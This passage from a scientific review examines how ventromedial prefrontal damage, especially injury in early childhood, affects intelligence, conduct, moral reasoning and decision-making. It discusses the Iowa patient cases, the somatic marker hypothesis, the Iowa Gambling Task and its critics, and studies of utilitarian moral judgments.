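Researchers first gave such patients a moral interview decades later, when Price, Daffner and colleagues (1990), in *The Comportmental Learning Disabilities of Early Frontal Lobe Damage*, presented two adults with the dilemma about the stolen drug. Kohlberg called the first two of his six stages of moral reasoning preconventional. At stage 1 people think about punishment, and at stage 2 about their own interests and fair exchange. At stage 3 they try to live up to what those around them expect. Nearly 80 percent of middle-class American boys have moved past the first two stages by adolescence.

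G.K. had bleeding around the brain in his first week of life. By the age of 31 he had been in psychiatric hospitals 27 times and in prison eight times. Once, after a ward attendant restricted him for bad behavior, he escaped from the locked unit, scratched the attendant's car with broken glass, signed his own name and went back inside. His IQ was 96. He answered the dilemma at stage 3, saying that a human life matters more than money, but he reasoned at a lower level about a problem of his own. He had made a vulnerable woman pregnant, and he worried mainly about whether her father would kill him.

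M.H. was four when a car hit her. She later attacked her brother, sister and father, and social workers placed her baby in foster care. When asked whether a husband should steal a drug to save his dying wife, she reasoned at stage 1, the lowest on Kohlberg's scale of moral reasoning. She said he should not steal it because he would go to jail and then to the electric chair.

These two cases are weak evidence that intellect can develop normally without good conduct. M.H. had an IQ of 78. G.K.'s was average, but he did very badly on several tests of attention and mental flexibility. Both patients also failed a reasoning problem unrelated to morals. It showed four plants, two healthy and two sickly, which had received different combinations of plant food, water and leaf lotion. Neither patient could work out that the plant food made the difference. In an earlier study of middle-class children,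 only 15 percent of sixth-graders showed no grasp of this kind of reasoning.

### The two Iowa patients

In 1999, the neuropsychologist Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and others at the University of Iowa published the best-known study of early injuries. It describes a 20-year-old woman, A, and a 23-year-old man, B.

A car ran over patient A when she was 15 months old, and she seemed to recover within days. When she was three, her parents noticed that punishment had hardly any effect on her. Her teachers thought her intelligent, but she seldom finished her work. She stole from her family and from shops, lied constantly and attacked people. At 14 she went into the first of several treatment facilities. She had a baby at 18 and was dangerously insensitive to its needs. She could not keep any of the jobs others arranged for her.

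B was three months old when surgeons removed a tumor from his right frontal lobe. He had only mild difficulties in his first years at school, and he graduated from high school. Then, with nobody organizing his days, he got much worse. He watched television, ran up large debts, stole clumsily, threatened people and sometimes assaulted them. He fathered a child he did not support. Neither he nor A expressed any guilt.

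Both patients scored normally on tests of general knowledge, arithmetic, memory, language and reasoning. On six parts of the Wechsler test, they scored between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A read better than 86 percent of people her age, and B better than 63 percent. However, both did very badly on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another under strict rules. They scored at the 1st percentile on most of the five attempts. A also kept using old rules in the card sorting test, which B passed.

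The researchers then gave them four of the five kinds of task that EVR had passed. A and B thought of few ways to solve conflicts between people and paid little attention to the consequences of actions. On Kohlberg's interview they reasoned at the preconventional level, which is typical of ten-year-olds, and focused mostly on how to avoid punishment.

They also played a gambling card game in which the decks that pay most at first lose money in the long run. Both kept choosing those decks. Electrodes on their skin measured tiny changes in sweating, a sign of emotional arousal. After some practice, healthy players begin to sweat slightly before they take a risky card. A and B never did, although they reacted normally to a sudden loud noise. The table compares them with the patients injured as adults whom the same team had studied.

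| | A and B, injured before 16 months | Patients injured as adults |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence tests | Normal | Normal |
| Conduct | Theft, lying and violence, with problems since childhood | Impulsive and unreliable; they mostly harm themselves and rarely steal or attack |
| Guilt | None expressed | More, according to the clinicians' impression |
| Social problems described in words | Few solutions, little thought of consequences | Normal |
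| Moral reasoning | Preconventional | Normal; EVR reached the level of most adults or higher |
| Gambling game | Kept choosing the losing decks | The same |
| Sweating before a risky choice | Absent | Absent |

People injured in childhood resemble people injured as adults in their gambling and bodily reactions, but differ in what they know about right and wrong. The Iowa team explained this difference by what each group had learned before the injury. In their view, the damaged region normally links situations to the emotions that punishment and reward have produced in the past. An adult who loses these links still knows the facts about right and wrong. A child who never forms them does not learn from punishment and reward in the usual way, and so may never learn those facts.

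This explanation fits the results, but the contrast in moral reasoning may have other causes. EVR's verbal skill may have helped him in the interview, while a later study that seems to include A and B suggests that their verbal IQs were probably only in the low nineties. The healthy comparison group had the same amount of schooling as A and B, so a lack of education does not explain why the two did worse than that group. It is harder to say how much worse they did than patients of equal verbal ability who were injured as adults.

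### Seven patients selected for their injury

A and B came to attention with severe behavior problems, so their cases cannot show what usually happens after an early injury. *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues, 2009) covers all seven patients in the Iowa registry who had damage largely confined to the prefrontal cortex from before about age five, an available parent, and no family history of serious mental illness. Two of the seven match A and B in sex, cause of injury and approximate age, and are very likely the same people. Those two had IQs of 99 and 98.

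Six of the seven patients had severe social problems, and five of those six had a normal or nearly normal intellect. The sixth had an IQ of 71. The seventh patient, a nine-year-old girl with an IQ of 93, got along well at school and elsewhere, apart from occasional aggression toward her siblings. The psychologist who rated the patients' behavior knew the purpose of the study, which could have biased the ratings. However, the parents independently described the same six patients as more impulsive than the girl.

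Anderson and colleagues also examined seven people who had suffered damage elsewhere in the brain as children. None had severe social problems, though three had mild ones. The five who were still at school all needed special help with schoolwork or perception. This is only partial evidence for a double dissociation. One group lost social competence and the other lost some academic skills, but everyone in the second group had a total IQ in the average range or better.

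The scans do not tie the problems to vmPFC damage in particular. The girl who did well had lost at least three quarters of the inner orbital surface on the right, more than anyone else in the group. Three of the six patients with severe problems had no visible damage to that surface on either side, though all three had damage to the white matter deeper in the frontal lobes, which may have cut the region's connections. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the girl's sex protected her, since right-sided damage may matter less in women, as in the four matched adults whom Tranel's team compared. This is only a guess, because she is the one exception among seven patients.

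### Judgments that favor oneself

In 2014, Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues, also at Iowa, used simpler questions. They asked people whether various acts would be acceptable in short imaginary situations. Some of the acts broke a moral rule or hurt somebody for the benefit of the person doing them. According to a review by Lloyd, Montoya and colleagues, *Unravelling moral cognition in acquired brain injury*, the sample included eight patients whose vmPFC was damaged between birth and the age of 16 and a half. They were 17 to 37 when tested. The comparison groups were 12 healthy people, six patients whose vmPFC was damaged between the ages of 33 and 59, and nine patients with damage elsewhere.

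The patients injured early approved of more of the self-serving acts than the comparison groups. Like healthy people, the patients injured as adults rejected these acts, but they gave unusual answers to harder dilemmas in which harming one person saves several others. According to the University of Iowa (2014), the earlier the damage occurred, the more self-serving the answers were. This would be expected if the region helps people learn moral standards but matters less for remembering them. However, eight patients, injured at ages spread across 16 years of childhood, are too few to show at what age the change occurs. Some of them may also have taken part in the earlier Iowa studies.

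Other research gives the trend some support. Lloyd and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of moral thinking after brain injury and concluded that earlier damage generally leads to greater impairment. In two of the studies, children with damage to particular brain areas reasoned less maturely than healthy children. One study had 16 patients and the other, *Moral reasoning in children with focal brain insults to frontotemporal regions*, had 15. The results for head injuries in general are mixed. One study of 25 young people found no difference in moral maturity, but another of the same size found one.

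A man injured at age nine resembles the adult patients more than he resembles A and B. Bahia, Takada and colleagues (2013) describe his case in *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality*. An iron bar from a sawmill hit his head and damaged the vmPFC on both sides. He had been a well-behaved boy and an excellent student, but he became disobedient and quarrelsome. As an adult he punched his son in front of the son's friends for almost no reason, then felt so guilty that he thought of suicide. His IQ was 109, and his scores on Raven's Matrices and card sorting were normal. Bahia and colleagues point out that a nine-year-old has already learned most social rules, which may be why he kept his sense of guilt. They also note that the bar had spared much of his left frontal lobe, which could explain it equally well.

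### B.W., whose abnormality was congenital

*Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes a 14-year-old, B.W., whose left vmPFC formed abnormally before birth, so unlike a baby injured at three months, he never had an intact brain. He had seizures from the age of four, and at six he began to lie, steal and defy adults. He persuaded friends to take money from their parents for him. At 11 he talked of suicide and spent a week in a psychiatric ward, where the staff came to suspect that he was trying to get a cell phone and an electric scooter. Months later he said that he had never meant to hurt himself. He set fire to things in his family's church, and he hit his father on the head with a wrench the day after his father had restrained him. His father said that B.W. showed no emotion during the attack. On a questionnaire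 about callous and antisocial traits, his parents' answers placed him above 99.8 percent of children.

B.W. had a verbal IQ of 94 and a performance IQ of 116, and unlike A, he did very well at card sorting. He had some trouble planning ahead on the Tower of Hanoi. He learned nothing during the gambling game, and his answers to Kohlberg's interview were preconventional.

B.W. did pass one moral test. He rated moral offenses as worse than breaches of convention, as his siblings did, and said that punching someone is wrong because it hurts. J.P. and G.K. could also give respectable answers to moral questions. J.S., who was injured at 56, hardly distinguished moral offenses from breaches of convention. So people injured in childhood can still gain some moral knowledge, and people injured as adults do not always keep all of theirs. But B.W., J.P. and G.K. each failed to develop mature reasoning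 about their own choices, the habit of acting on what they knew, or both.

The malformation may not have been the only cause of B.W.'s behavior. Surgeons operating on him for epilepsy in 2011 also found abnormal cells in his left amygdala and the nearby temporal lobe. Boes and colleagues doubt that these were the main cause, since many people with epilepsy have abnormal tissue in those areas and few behave like B.W. They compare him with two adults who had damage similar in size and location to his malformation, and whose conduct had changed little or not at all. Those adults presumably had healthy temporal lobes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of age.

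### Did intellect and conduct develop separately?

A, B, B.W. and most of the seven registry patients learned to read, calculate and solve puzzles about as well as other people, but their conduct stayed far behind, as did their moral reasoning in the cases where someone tested it. A child can evidently reach an average IQ without learning to behave decently, which is evidence that intelligence and moral conduct are partly separable in learning.

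The evidence that the injuries spared intelligence is weaker. Doctors can estimate an adult's IQ before an injury from school records or reading ability, but nobody knows what IQ an injured baby would otherwise have had. The seven registry patients had an average IQ of 92. A and B had college-educated parents, whose children tend to score above 100, so even an IQ of 98 or 99 may reflect a loss. Nearly all the patients tested on planning did poorly, including J.P., A, B and B.W. If planning is part of intelligence, then part of these patients' intelligence was impaired along with their conduct.

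A, B and B.W. grew up in stable homes, and their brothers and sisters behaved normally, which makes bad parenting or an inherited tendency a less likely explanation for their conduct. But a difficult child has a different childhood from an easy one in the same house. J.P.'s father whipped him, his classmates beat him up, and he changed schools repeatedly. A spent much of her adolescence in institutions, and B.W.'s mother taught him at home from the age of nine. Children learn about fairness partly from friends, and most of these patients had no lasting friendships. The injury may have held back their moral development indirectly, by making them impulsive and so depriving them of the friendships through which other children learn to reason about right and wrong.

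Early brain damage also changes how the rest of the brain develops. Boes and colleagues suggest that distant regions need signals from the vmPFC to mature normally, so a small early lesion could leave large parts of the brain working differently. But healthy tissue can also take over a lost function. As Price and colleagues point out, children who suffer severe damage to the left hemisphere before the age of five usually learn to speak almost normally, whereas an adult with the same damage would have lasting trouble with language. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith's small network likewise performed much better when connections were removed before training rather than after. Social conduct seems to be an exception, since the patients injured earliest do worst.

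This compensation weakens the case for separate learning. Intelligence and good conduct may normally develop with the help of the same frontal tissue, and after an early injury other parts of the brain may take over for intelligence but not for conduct. That would explain why the patients have a normal IQ and terrible conduct, even though intelligence and good conduct develop together in healthy children. The cases would still show that a brain can acquire intelligence without good conduct.

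Despite their abilities, none of the adults injured before the age of five managed to live independently for long. A, who read better than most people her age, depended entirely on her parents and social agencies.

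## Experiments on emotion and decisions

EVR could describe what a sensible person would do and then do something else. By the mid-1990s, Antonio Damasio's group at the University of Iowa had seen the same thing in other patients with vmPFC damage, and standard tests did not explain it. In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio (1996) reports that these patients had normal IQs, kept their factual and social knowledge, spoke and paid attention normally, and could hold information in mind for short periods. But they showed and felt little emotion in situations that would probably have moved them before the injury. Damasio suspected that this loss caused their bad decisions. His group measured the patients' emotional reactions and then devised a laboratory task that they would fail.

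### Skin responses to disturbing pictures

The Iowa team later measured small changes in sweating in A and B. These are called skin conductance responses, because sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, and they can occur even if the person reports no feeling. In *Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically*, Damasio, Tranel and Damasio (1990) found that patients with vmPFC damage responded abnormally to socially meaningful stimuli but normally to a loud noise.

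Damasio's 1996 paper describes how the group ran such experiments. Healthy people, patients with damage outside the frontal lobes, and patients with damage to both sides of the vmPFC looked at neutral pictures, such as landscapes and abstract patterns, and disturbing ones, such as mutilated bodies and scenes of social disaster. Healthy people and the patients with damage elsewhere responded to the disturbing pictures and hardly at all to the neutral ones. The patients with vmPFC damage did not respond even to the disturbing pictures. Loud noises and deep breaths still produced a normal response in these patients, so their sweat glands and the nerves controlling those glands were working.

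Something similar happens with faces. In *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition*, four patients with damage to both sides of the vmPFC recognized familiar faces normally, but their skin responses to these faces were no different from those to strangers' faces. Some people with damage further back in the brain cannot say whose face they are looking at, yet they sweat more when the face is familiar. Recognizing something and reacting to it emotionally therefore seem to depend on partly separate processes.

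The patients may mainly have difficulty anticipating emotional events. Levenson and others at the University of California, Berkeley, exposed patients with orbitofrontal damage to sudden loud sounds. The patients' bodies reacted normally when the sound was a surprise. But when the patients knew it was coming, their heart rates fell while they waited, unlike those of healthy people.

The evidence on what the patients feel is less consistent. Schneider and Koenigs cite one study in which patients with vmPFC damage reported a sharp drop in negative emotions. In another, such patients reported normal feelings when experimenters put them in various moods, and generally reported more negative feelings than other people. The patients with vmPFC damage whom Damasio's group chose for the picture experiment all made bad decisions in daily life already, so the result cannot show whether people with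 the same damage and good judgment also lose the skin response. If they do, its absence would not explain much about the bad decisions.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio's explanation of the patients' behavior, which his team also applied to A and B, is the somatic marker hypothesis. A somatic marker is a bodily signal, or the brain's imitation of one, that labels an option as good or bad. Suppose a woman once lost her savings to a charming acquaintance, and a similar man now asks her for a loan. According to the hypothesis, her vmPFC stores only the link between this kind of situation and the distress that followed. Other parts of the cortex store the facts, and structures such as the amygdala produce the emotion.

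As she considers the request, she remembers the earlier loss and imagines lending the money. The link reactivates her distress. Her heart or stomach may actually react, and her brain then registers the change. Damasio also allows for a shortcut, the "as if body loop", in which the brain regions that monitor the body behave as if it had changed. Either way, the distress accompanies the thought of making the loan. If she notices it, it works as an alarm. If she doesn't, it can still bias her against the loan, perhaps through chemical messengers such as dopamine. She can then drop that option quickly and reason about the others.

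If her vmPFC were damaged, she would still remember the earlier loss and could explain why the loan was risky, but the memory would no longer bring back the distress. Lending and refusing would seem about equally attractive, and she would have to reason through every possible outcome. This would explain why EVR spent hours comparing restaurants. Damasio also attributes random and impulsive choices to missing markers. But if missing markers can explain both very slow and very hasty decisions, the speed of a patient's decisions cannot test the hypothesis.

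Colombetti (2008), in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, argues that nobody has clearly formulated the somatic marker hypothesis, and finds at least two versions of it, one general and one more specific. In the general version, preferences consist in practice of bodily states, and a person needs these states to make any decision. Patients with vmPFC damage make many everyday decisions without trouble, which is hard to reconcile with the general version unless they have another source of markers.

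### The Iowa Gambling Task

*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced the card game that A and B later played, now known as the Iowa Gambling Task. The player receives $2,000 in play money and four decks that look the same, and turns over one card at a time from any deck. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The player does not know in advance how large the penalties are, when they will come, or that the game ends after 100 cards.

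| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties over ten cards | Net result over ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totaling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Frequent and small, totaling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | Rarer and larger, totaling $250 | +$250 |

The expected result of one card is

gain − (chance of a penalty × average penalty)

The average result per card is $100 − (0.5 × $250), or −$25, for deck A and $100 − (0.1 × $1,250), also −$25, for deck B. Ten cards from either deck therefore lose $250 on average. Ten cards from C or D bring in $500 and cost $250 in penalties, so the player gains $250.

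The healthy comparison group of 21 women and 23 men tried all four decks, gradually shifted to C and D, and settled on them about halfway through. The four men and two women with vmPFC damage kept choosing mostly from A and B. Damasio reports that they used up their money and had to borrow more. This was the first laboratory task to detect the problem these patients had in daily life.

Good players seem to go by a rough impression of the decks, much as people do when they choose a business partner, rather than work out the payoffs exactly. The Iowa group asked some healthy people with superior memory and high IQs to think aloud and keep track of the penalties, and even they could not give the net result for each deck.

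Bechara and Damasio's group considered three explanations for the patients' failure. Large gains might attract them unusually strongly, losses might not bother them, or they might respond only to immediate prospects. In a variant of the game, every card carried a penalty and the rewards were unpredictable. The patients still chose badly, so the group favored the third explanation. But Maia and McClelland (2004) point out in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* that a card's gain and penalty arrive together, and no choice leads to a loss that appears only later in the game. Even a player who cared only about the next card would do better with C and D.

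### Sweating before a risky card

Healthy players sweated in the few seconds before they took a card from a bad deck, and this response grew as the game went on. They showed no comparable response before they chose from a good deck. A and B lacked this response to the bad decks, as did the patients injured as adults, although those injured as adults reacted normally once they had lost money.

In 1997 the group tested whether the sweating began before players understood the game. The experimenters stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask players what they knew and felt about it. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) reports that healthy players said they had no idea which decks were better until about the fiftieth card. They then had a hunch, and by about the eightieth card most could say confidently which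 decks were good. However, they had begun to sweat before risky choices, and to prefer the good decks, while they still said they had no idea. Some players never worked out the game but still played well.

Several of the patients could say which decks were bad, but they kept choosing from them and still did not sweat beforehand. The researchers concluded that people can choose well before they consciously know which choice is better, and that knowing this is not enough to make them choose well.

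### What healthy players know

The claim that players choose well before they know which decks are better rested on very general questions. People often leave things out in answering these, for instance because they are not yet sure of them. Maia and McClelland therefore had 20 students play the game and answer much more specific questions at the same points. The students rated each deck, said which one they would choose if they had to stay with it, and estimated the gains, the average penalty and how often penalties came. Another 20 students played with the original questions. The two groups played about equally well, so there was no sign that the detailed questions had taught players the answers.

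Most students who answered the detailed questions could already identify a good deck when the experimenters first asked, after 20 cards. Maia and McClelland counted a deck as good if it had paid best in that student's experience so far, since students couldn't know which cards were still to come. Nearly every student who chose well could also say which deck was better. Apart from one who seemed to play at random, only one student chose well without giving figures that would justify the choice, and her comments about the decks showed that she knew enough to make it. Maia and McClelland add that the early preference for the good decks in the 1997 data was not statistically significant.

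Maia and McClelland acknowledge that this does not prove that conscious knowledge guides players' choices. People might give a good explanation when asked but choose by some other process. But the game no longer shows that unconscious signals guide people before they know what they are doing.

The meaning of the sweating is also in doubt. In the original game, the bad decks had both the worse average result and the greater variation between cards. Maia and McClelland describe a 2002 experiment by Tomb and colleagues in which the good decks varied more. Players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, even though they preferred them. Damasio's group replied that this sweating might reflect pleasant anticipation. That is possible, but then players could not tell good decks from bad ones by sweating alone. They would need some other bodily signal, and by 2004 the group had not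 found one.

In their 2005 reply, Bechara and colleagues argued that the critics had attacked a minor point, because the hypothesis requires an emotional signal whether or not the signal or the player's knowledge of the decks is conscious. They also asked why the patients who knew which decks were bad did not sweat, if conscious knowledge causes the sweating. Maia and McClelland had already suggested an answer. The damage might have cut the paths from the patients' knowledge to both their bodily reactions and their choices, without the reactions playing any part in the choices.

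Bechara and colleagues also took the new data as further evidence that knowledge alone does not produce good decisions, since even the healthy students knew the best decks more reliably than they chose them. Maia and McClelland (2005) replied with a simpler explanation, that players who are unsure what the decks will do next should sometimes try the others to learn more about them. They reported that by the fiftieth card at least 80 percent of their students knew that decks C and D were the good ones. The 1997 data showed no significant difference in sweating before about that point, so conscious knowledge could have caused the later difference.

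The patients' results are better supported than the theory about healthy players. Both sides accept that some patients know which decks are bad and choose them anyway, but disagree about whether a missing bodily signal is the reason.

### Decks that win at first

The order of the cards suggests a different reason why patients with vmPFC damage choose badly. They may be able to learn which decks pay but unable to change their behavior when the decks stop paying. Decks A and B do better than C and D early in the game, and deck B pays $100 on nine cards in a row before the player loses $1,250. To play well, a person has to be attracted to these decks at first and then give them up.

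Rolls and colleagues had observed this difficulty in 1994 in a much simpler task. Patients with damage to the lower frontal lobes won points by touching one pattern on a screen and by not touching another. After the patients had learned this, the experimenters reversed the rule. The patients could say that the rule had changed, but they kept responding as before. In 2003 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found that patients whose damage was confined to the vmPFC also learned such a rule normally but had trouble when it was reversed. In both studies, patients who did worse at this "reversal learning" had more trouble in their daily lives.

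Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, then applied the idea to the gambling game. They changed only the order of the cards, so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. Patients with vmPFC damage did about as well as healthy people on this version. This is a problem for the somatic marker hypothesis, because patients with no signal to warn them about bad decks should have failed the reordered game too.

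Bechara and colleagues replied that a person needs a stop signal to give up a choice that used to pay, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. They also noted that the patients leave a bad deck after a loss, as healthy players do, but return to it sooner and more often. A mathematical analysis of their choices suggested that the latest result influences them more than everything before it. Many patients with vmPFC damage also do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which requires them to give up an old rule for a new one.

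Maia and McClelland answered the last point by noting that card sorting requires people to switch their attention from one feature to another, such as from color to shape, and that this ability depends more on the sides of the prefrontal cortex. They also argued that reversal learning does not need a signal from the body. The vmPFC connects directly to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions, and damage to the part of the striatum that receives these connections also impairs reversal learning. Sending a signal through the body would be a slow and noisy way to achieve the same result. Damasio's "as if" loop also bypasses the body, which makes his account harder to refute and to distinguish from theirs.

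The reordered game is the most informative of these experiments because it removed one difficulty and the patients' impairment largely disappeared. Messimeris and colleagues likewise find that studies fairly consistently report trouble with reversal learning after vmPFC damage, although one study did not. The damage clearly interferes with changing a choice when its results change, but it is much less certain that it does so by removing an emotional signal.

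### How much a failure on the task proves

Schneider and Koenigs cite two studies in which patients with vmPFC damage did poorly on the game at different times, and more recent experiments have found the same impairment. Messimeris and colleagues consider the results difficult to interpret because the game combines fixed gains, unpredictable losses, a misleading start and a lot to keep track of, and a person may do badly because of any of these. A good score also does not guarantee good conduct, since J.S. did well on a gambling task of this kind but assaulted hospital staff.

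Damage outside the vmPFC can also lower the score. Fellows and Farah found that patients with dorsolateral damage did poorly too, but that trouble with reversal learning explained the failure only of patients with vmPFC damage. Bechara and colleagues agreed that dorsolateral damage can impair performance, and attributed this to defects in working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) and other thinking skills.

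Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1998), in *Dissociation Of Working Memory from Decision Making within the Human Prefrontal Cortex*, reported a double dissociation between the gambling game and tests of remembering something across a short delay. Of nine patients with vmPFC damage, the four with damage further forward failed only the gambling game, while the five with damage further back failed the memory tests as well. Patients with damage to the upper part of the right prefrontal cortex failed only the memory tests, and patients with similar damage on the left passed both.

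Only four of the nine patients with vmPFC damage did poorly at gambling alone, so the separation between decision-making and working memory was incomplete from the start. The later results on dorsolateral damage weaken the claim that working memory can fail while decision-making is spared, because a person with poor working memory may well fail the gambling game too. Better support comes from the study of 344 patients that Schneider and Koenigs cite, which linked poor gambling scores most strongly to vmPFC damage, and poor executive function to damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes. The evidence is fairly good that people can lose the ability to choose well but keep their working memory. But working memory is only one part of intelligence, and the gambling game doesn't test moral conduct.

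### Failures of self-interest

Patients who chose badly in the gambling game hurt only themselves, though they had good reason to want the money. Many of their failures outside the game also did not involve morality. Schneider and Koenigs describe experiments in which patients with vmPFC damage had to make a financial plan or search for an apartment. They came up with fewer workable solutions than healthy people, and they took longer in the apartment search. In another study, patients had trouble thinking of solutions whether the problem was an angry friend at a party or a restaurant bill they could not pay. EVR had thought of as many options as healthy people did, so this difficulty varies from patient to patient.

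Some patients also have less consistent preferences. Someone who prefers apples to pears and pears to plums should choose apples over plums. Patients with vmPFC damage break this pattern more often than other people, even when choosing between simple things such as foods, colors or famous people. Popular brand names also influence their preferences less than usual.

One explanation is that the vmPFC helps people compare different things on a common scale of value, much as prices let a shopper compare a coat with a concert ticket. Messimeris and colleagues examined whether lesion studies support this idea, and whether the same scale covers other people's welfare and social rules. If it does, damage to a single process could disturb a patient's choice of lunch or spouse and their answers to moral dilemmas.

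The reviewed studies support a limited version of the idea. Patients with vmPFC damage can usually still enjoy things. They rated winning money as just as pleasant as healthy people did, and in a large group of combat veterans, damage to both sides of the vmPFC did not make a loss of pleasure more likely. Patients can also make simple choices, with only small inconsistencies in their preferences. Some studies found that they take more risks or care less about delayed rewards, but others found no difference. Studies more consistently find that they have trouble revising the value of something when circumstances change. For example, patients kept choosing a food after they had eaten their fill of it.

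The damage also seems to affect the valuation of things more than the valuation of actions. In one experiment, patients had trouble learning which of several decks paid more, but not which of two hand movements did. Messimeris and colleagues suggest that other regions, including the lower part of the striatum, can support many ordinary choices without the vmPFC. So the damage appears to make people's valuations less stable and less responsive to new information, without destroying their ability to value things.

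Patients like EVR are therefore poor examples of people who pursue selfish aims with their intelligence intact. A competent selfish person would have taken the money from decks C and D and kept his savings out of a doubtful partnership. Bechara and colleagues note, however, that patients with vmPFC damage make better decisions than healthy people on certain tasks where emotion impairs judgment.

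## Experiments on moral judgment and on acting for others

The gambling game involved only the player, and EVR's moral interview scored his reasoning rather than his conclusions, so neither can show whether vmPFC damage changes what people think is right. In 2007, two research groups tested this by giving patients short moral dilemmas and recording their answers. More recent experiments measure conduct by letting patients win or earn money for a stranger.

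### Sacrificing one person to save several

In one moral dilemma, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and someone can turn it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In another version, the only way to stop it is to push a person off a bridge into its path. Each act kills one person and saves five, but people react much more strongly to the push. Psychologists call a dilemma personal if the act directly causes someone serious harm, as the push does, and impersonal if the harm is less direct. Accepting either act is a "utilitarian" answer, named after the theory that people ought to do whatever produces the most happiness, counting everyone's happiness equally.

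In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) gave 50 stories to six people who had suffered damage to both sides of the vmPFC as adults, 12 people with brain damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people. The six with vmPFC damage had IQs from 84 to 143, with an average of 106. None of them had normal skin responses to disturbing pictures, and relatives' reports and interviews indicated that they had lost much of their capacity for empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

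Eighteen of the stories raised no moral issue, 11 were impersonal dilemmas and 21 were personal ones. Each ended with a yes-or-no question about whether the test-taker would do a certain thing to achieve a certain result. The patients answered the non-moral and impersonal stories much as everyone else did. They also agreed with everyone else on eight of the personal stories, such as one about abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, and every patient said no to all eight.

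The patients differed on the other 13 personal stories, which divided opinion within the comparison groups and took healthy people longer to answer. In one of these, a parent can save other people by smothering their own baby. Overall, the odds that a patient would say yes were 4.7 times the odds for a healthy person and 5.4 times the odds for someone with brain damage elsewhere. If half of the healthy people accepted an act, about 82 percent of the patients would. On each of the 13 stories, a larger share of patients said yes than of either comparison group.

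Ciaramelli, Muccioli and colleagues (2007), in *Selective deficit in personal moral judgment following damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, found a similar result in seven other patients and 12 healthy people. The patients accepted more of the personal violations than the healthy people did, and decided faster. Their speed suggests that they lacked something that makes other people hesitate, rather than that they had trouble thinking the dilemmas through.

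Kahane and Shackel (2008), in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, objected that many of the stories had little to do with utilitarianism. They asked five professional moral philosophers to sort the stories, and fewer than half of the moral stories, including only eight of the 13 divisive ones, set the greater good against a duty. In a reply printed with the objection, Koenigs's team sorted its data by the philosophers' categories. On the 15 stories with a real utilitarian option, the patients chose it 71 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for healthy people and 49 percent for people with other brain damage. The original conclusion therefore held, though the gap was smaller than the odds might suggest.

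The reply also covered nine stories in which the harmful act would serve only the person's own interest. Patients accepted these acts 6 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for healthy people and 10 percent for people with other brain damage. Someone who had stopped caring about right and wrong should have accepted many more. (People injured in childhood did approve of more self-serving acts in the later Iowa study.) The patients also did not always favor the greater number. Every patient rejected eight of the acts, and according to the philosophers, two of those eight were clear cases of pursuing the greater good at the expense of a duty.

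### Whether a missing emotion explains the answers

Koenigs and his coauthors think the patients fell back on rules they had learned, one against harming people and another in favor of saving as many as possible. When only the first rule applies, as with the abandoned baby, the patients follow it and answer like anyone else. When the two rules conflict, most people's horror at the act counts heavily against it, but the patients feel less of that horror.

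Moretto, Làdavas and colleagues (2010) tested this in *A psychophysiological investigation of moral judgment after ventromedial prefrontal damage* by measuring sweating while people considered the dilemmas. Among healthy people, those with stronger skin responses gave fewer utilitarian answers. Patients with vmPFC damage again approved of more personal violations, and they had no such response before approving of them. The somatic marker hypothesis would predict this result. But as with the gambling game, the damage might remove the sweating and change the answers separately.

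Damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is essential for memory, has the opposite effect. In McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues' *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (2016), patients with this damage on both sides gave fewer utilitarian answers than healthy people and showed more arousal. Greater willingness to sacrifice someone is therefore not a general effect of brain damage. Arousal and disapproval also rose together in these patients, as one would expect if emotion influences their judgments, but this too is only a correlation.

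Other evidence fits the emotional explanation less well. Healthy people rated the acts in the eight easy stories and the 13 divisive ones as about equally disturbing, so the strength of the emotion alone cannot explain why patients differed on only one set. Koenigs's team can answer that emotion matters only where the rules conflict. According to Messimeris and colleagues, however, patients in a later study gave more utilitarian answers whether the harm was direct or indirect, which is harder for the team to explain.

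*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* describes a problem for a broader theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene, in which emotion and deliberate reasoning compete to produce a moral judgment. Greene attributed utilitarian decisions partly to a region at the front of the brain that overlapped with the patients' damage. If he was right about that region, the patients should have made fewer such decisions.

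### Leniency toward failed attempts to harm

Suppose a woman stirs white powder into a friend's coffee, believing it is poison, but it is sugar and the friend is fine. Most people still condemn her. In *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) asked nine patients with damage to both sides of the vmPFC, seven people with brain damage elsewhere and eight healthy people to judge stories like this. The stories covered all four combinations of whether the person meant harm and whether harm occurred. Participants rated each act from 1 (morally forbidden) to 7 (morally permissible).

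The patients gave normal ratings for harmless acts, accidents, and deliberate harm that succeeded, but they were much more lenient than either comparison group toward failed attempts to harm. All nine rated a failed attempt, such as trying to poison a friend, as more permissible than an accident that hurt someone, such as poisoning a friend by mistake. The comparison groups rated the accidents as slightly more permissible.

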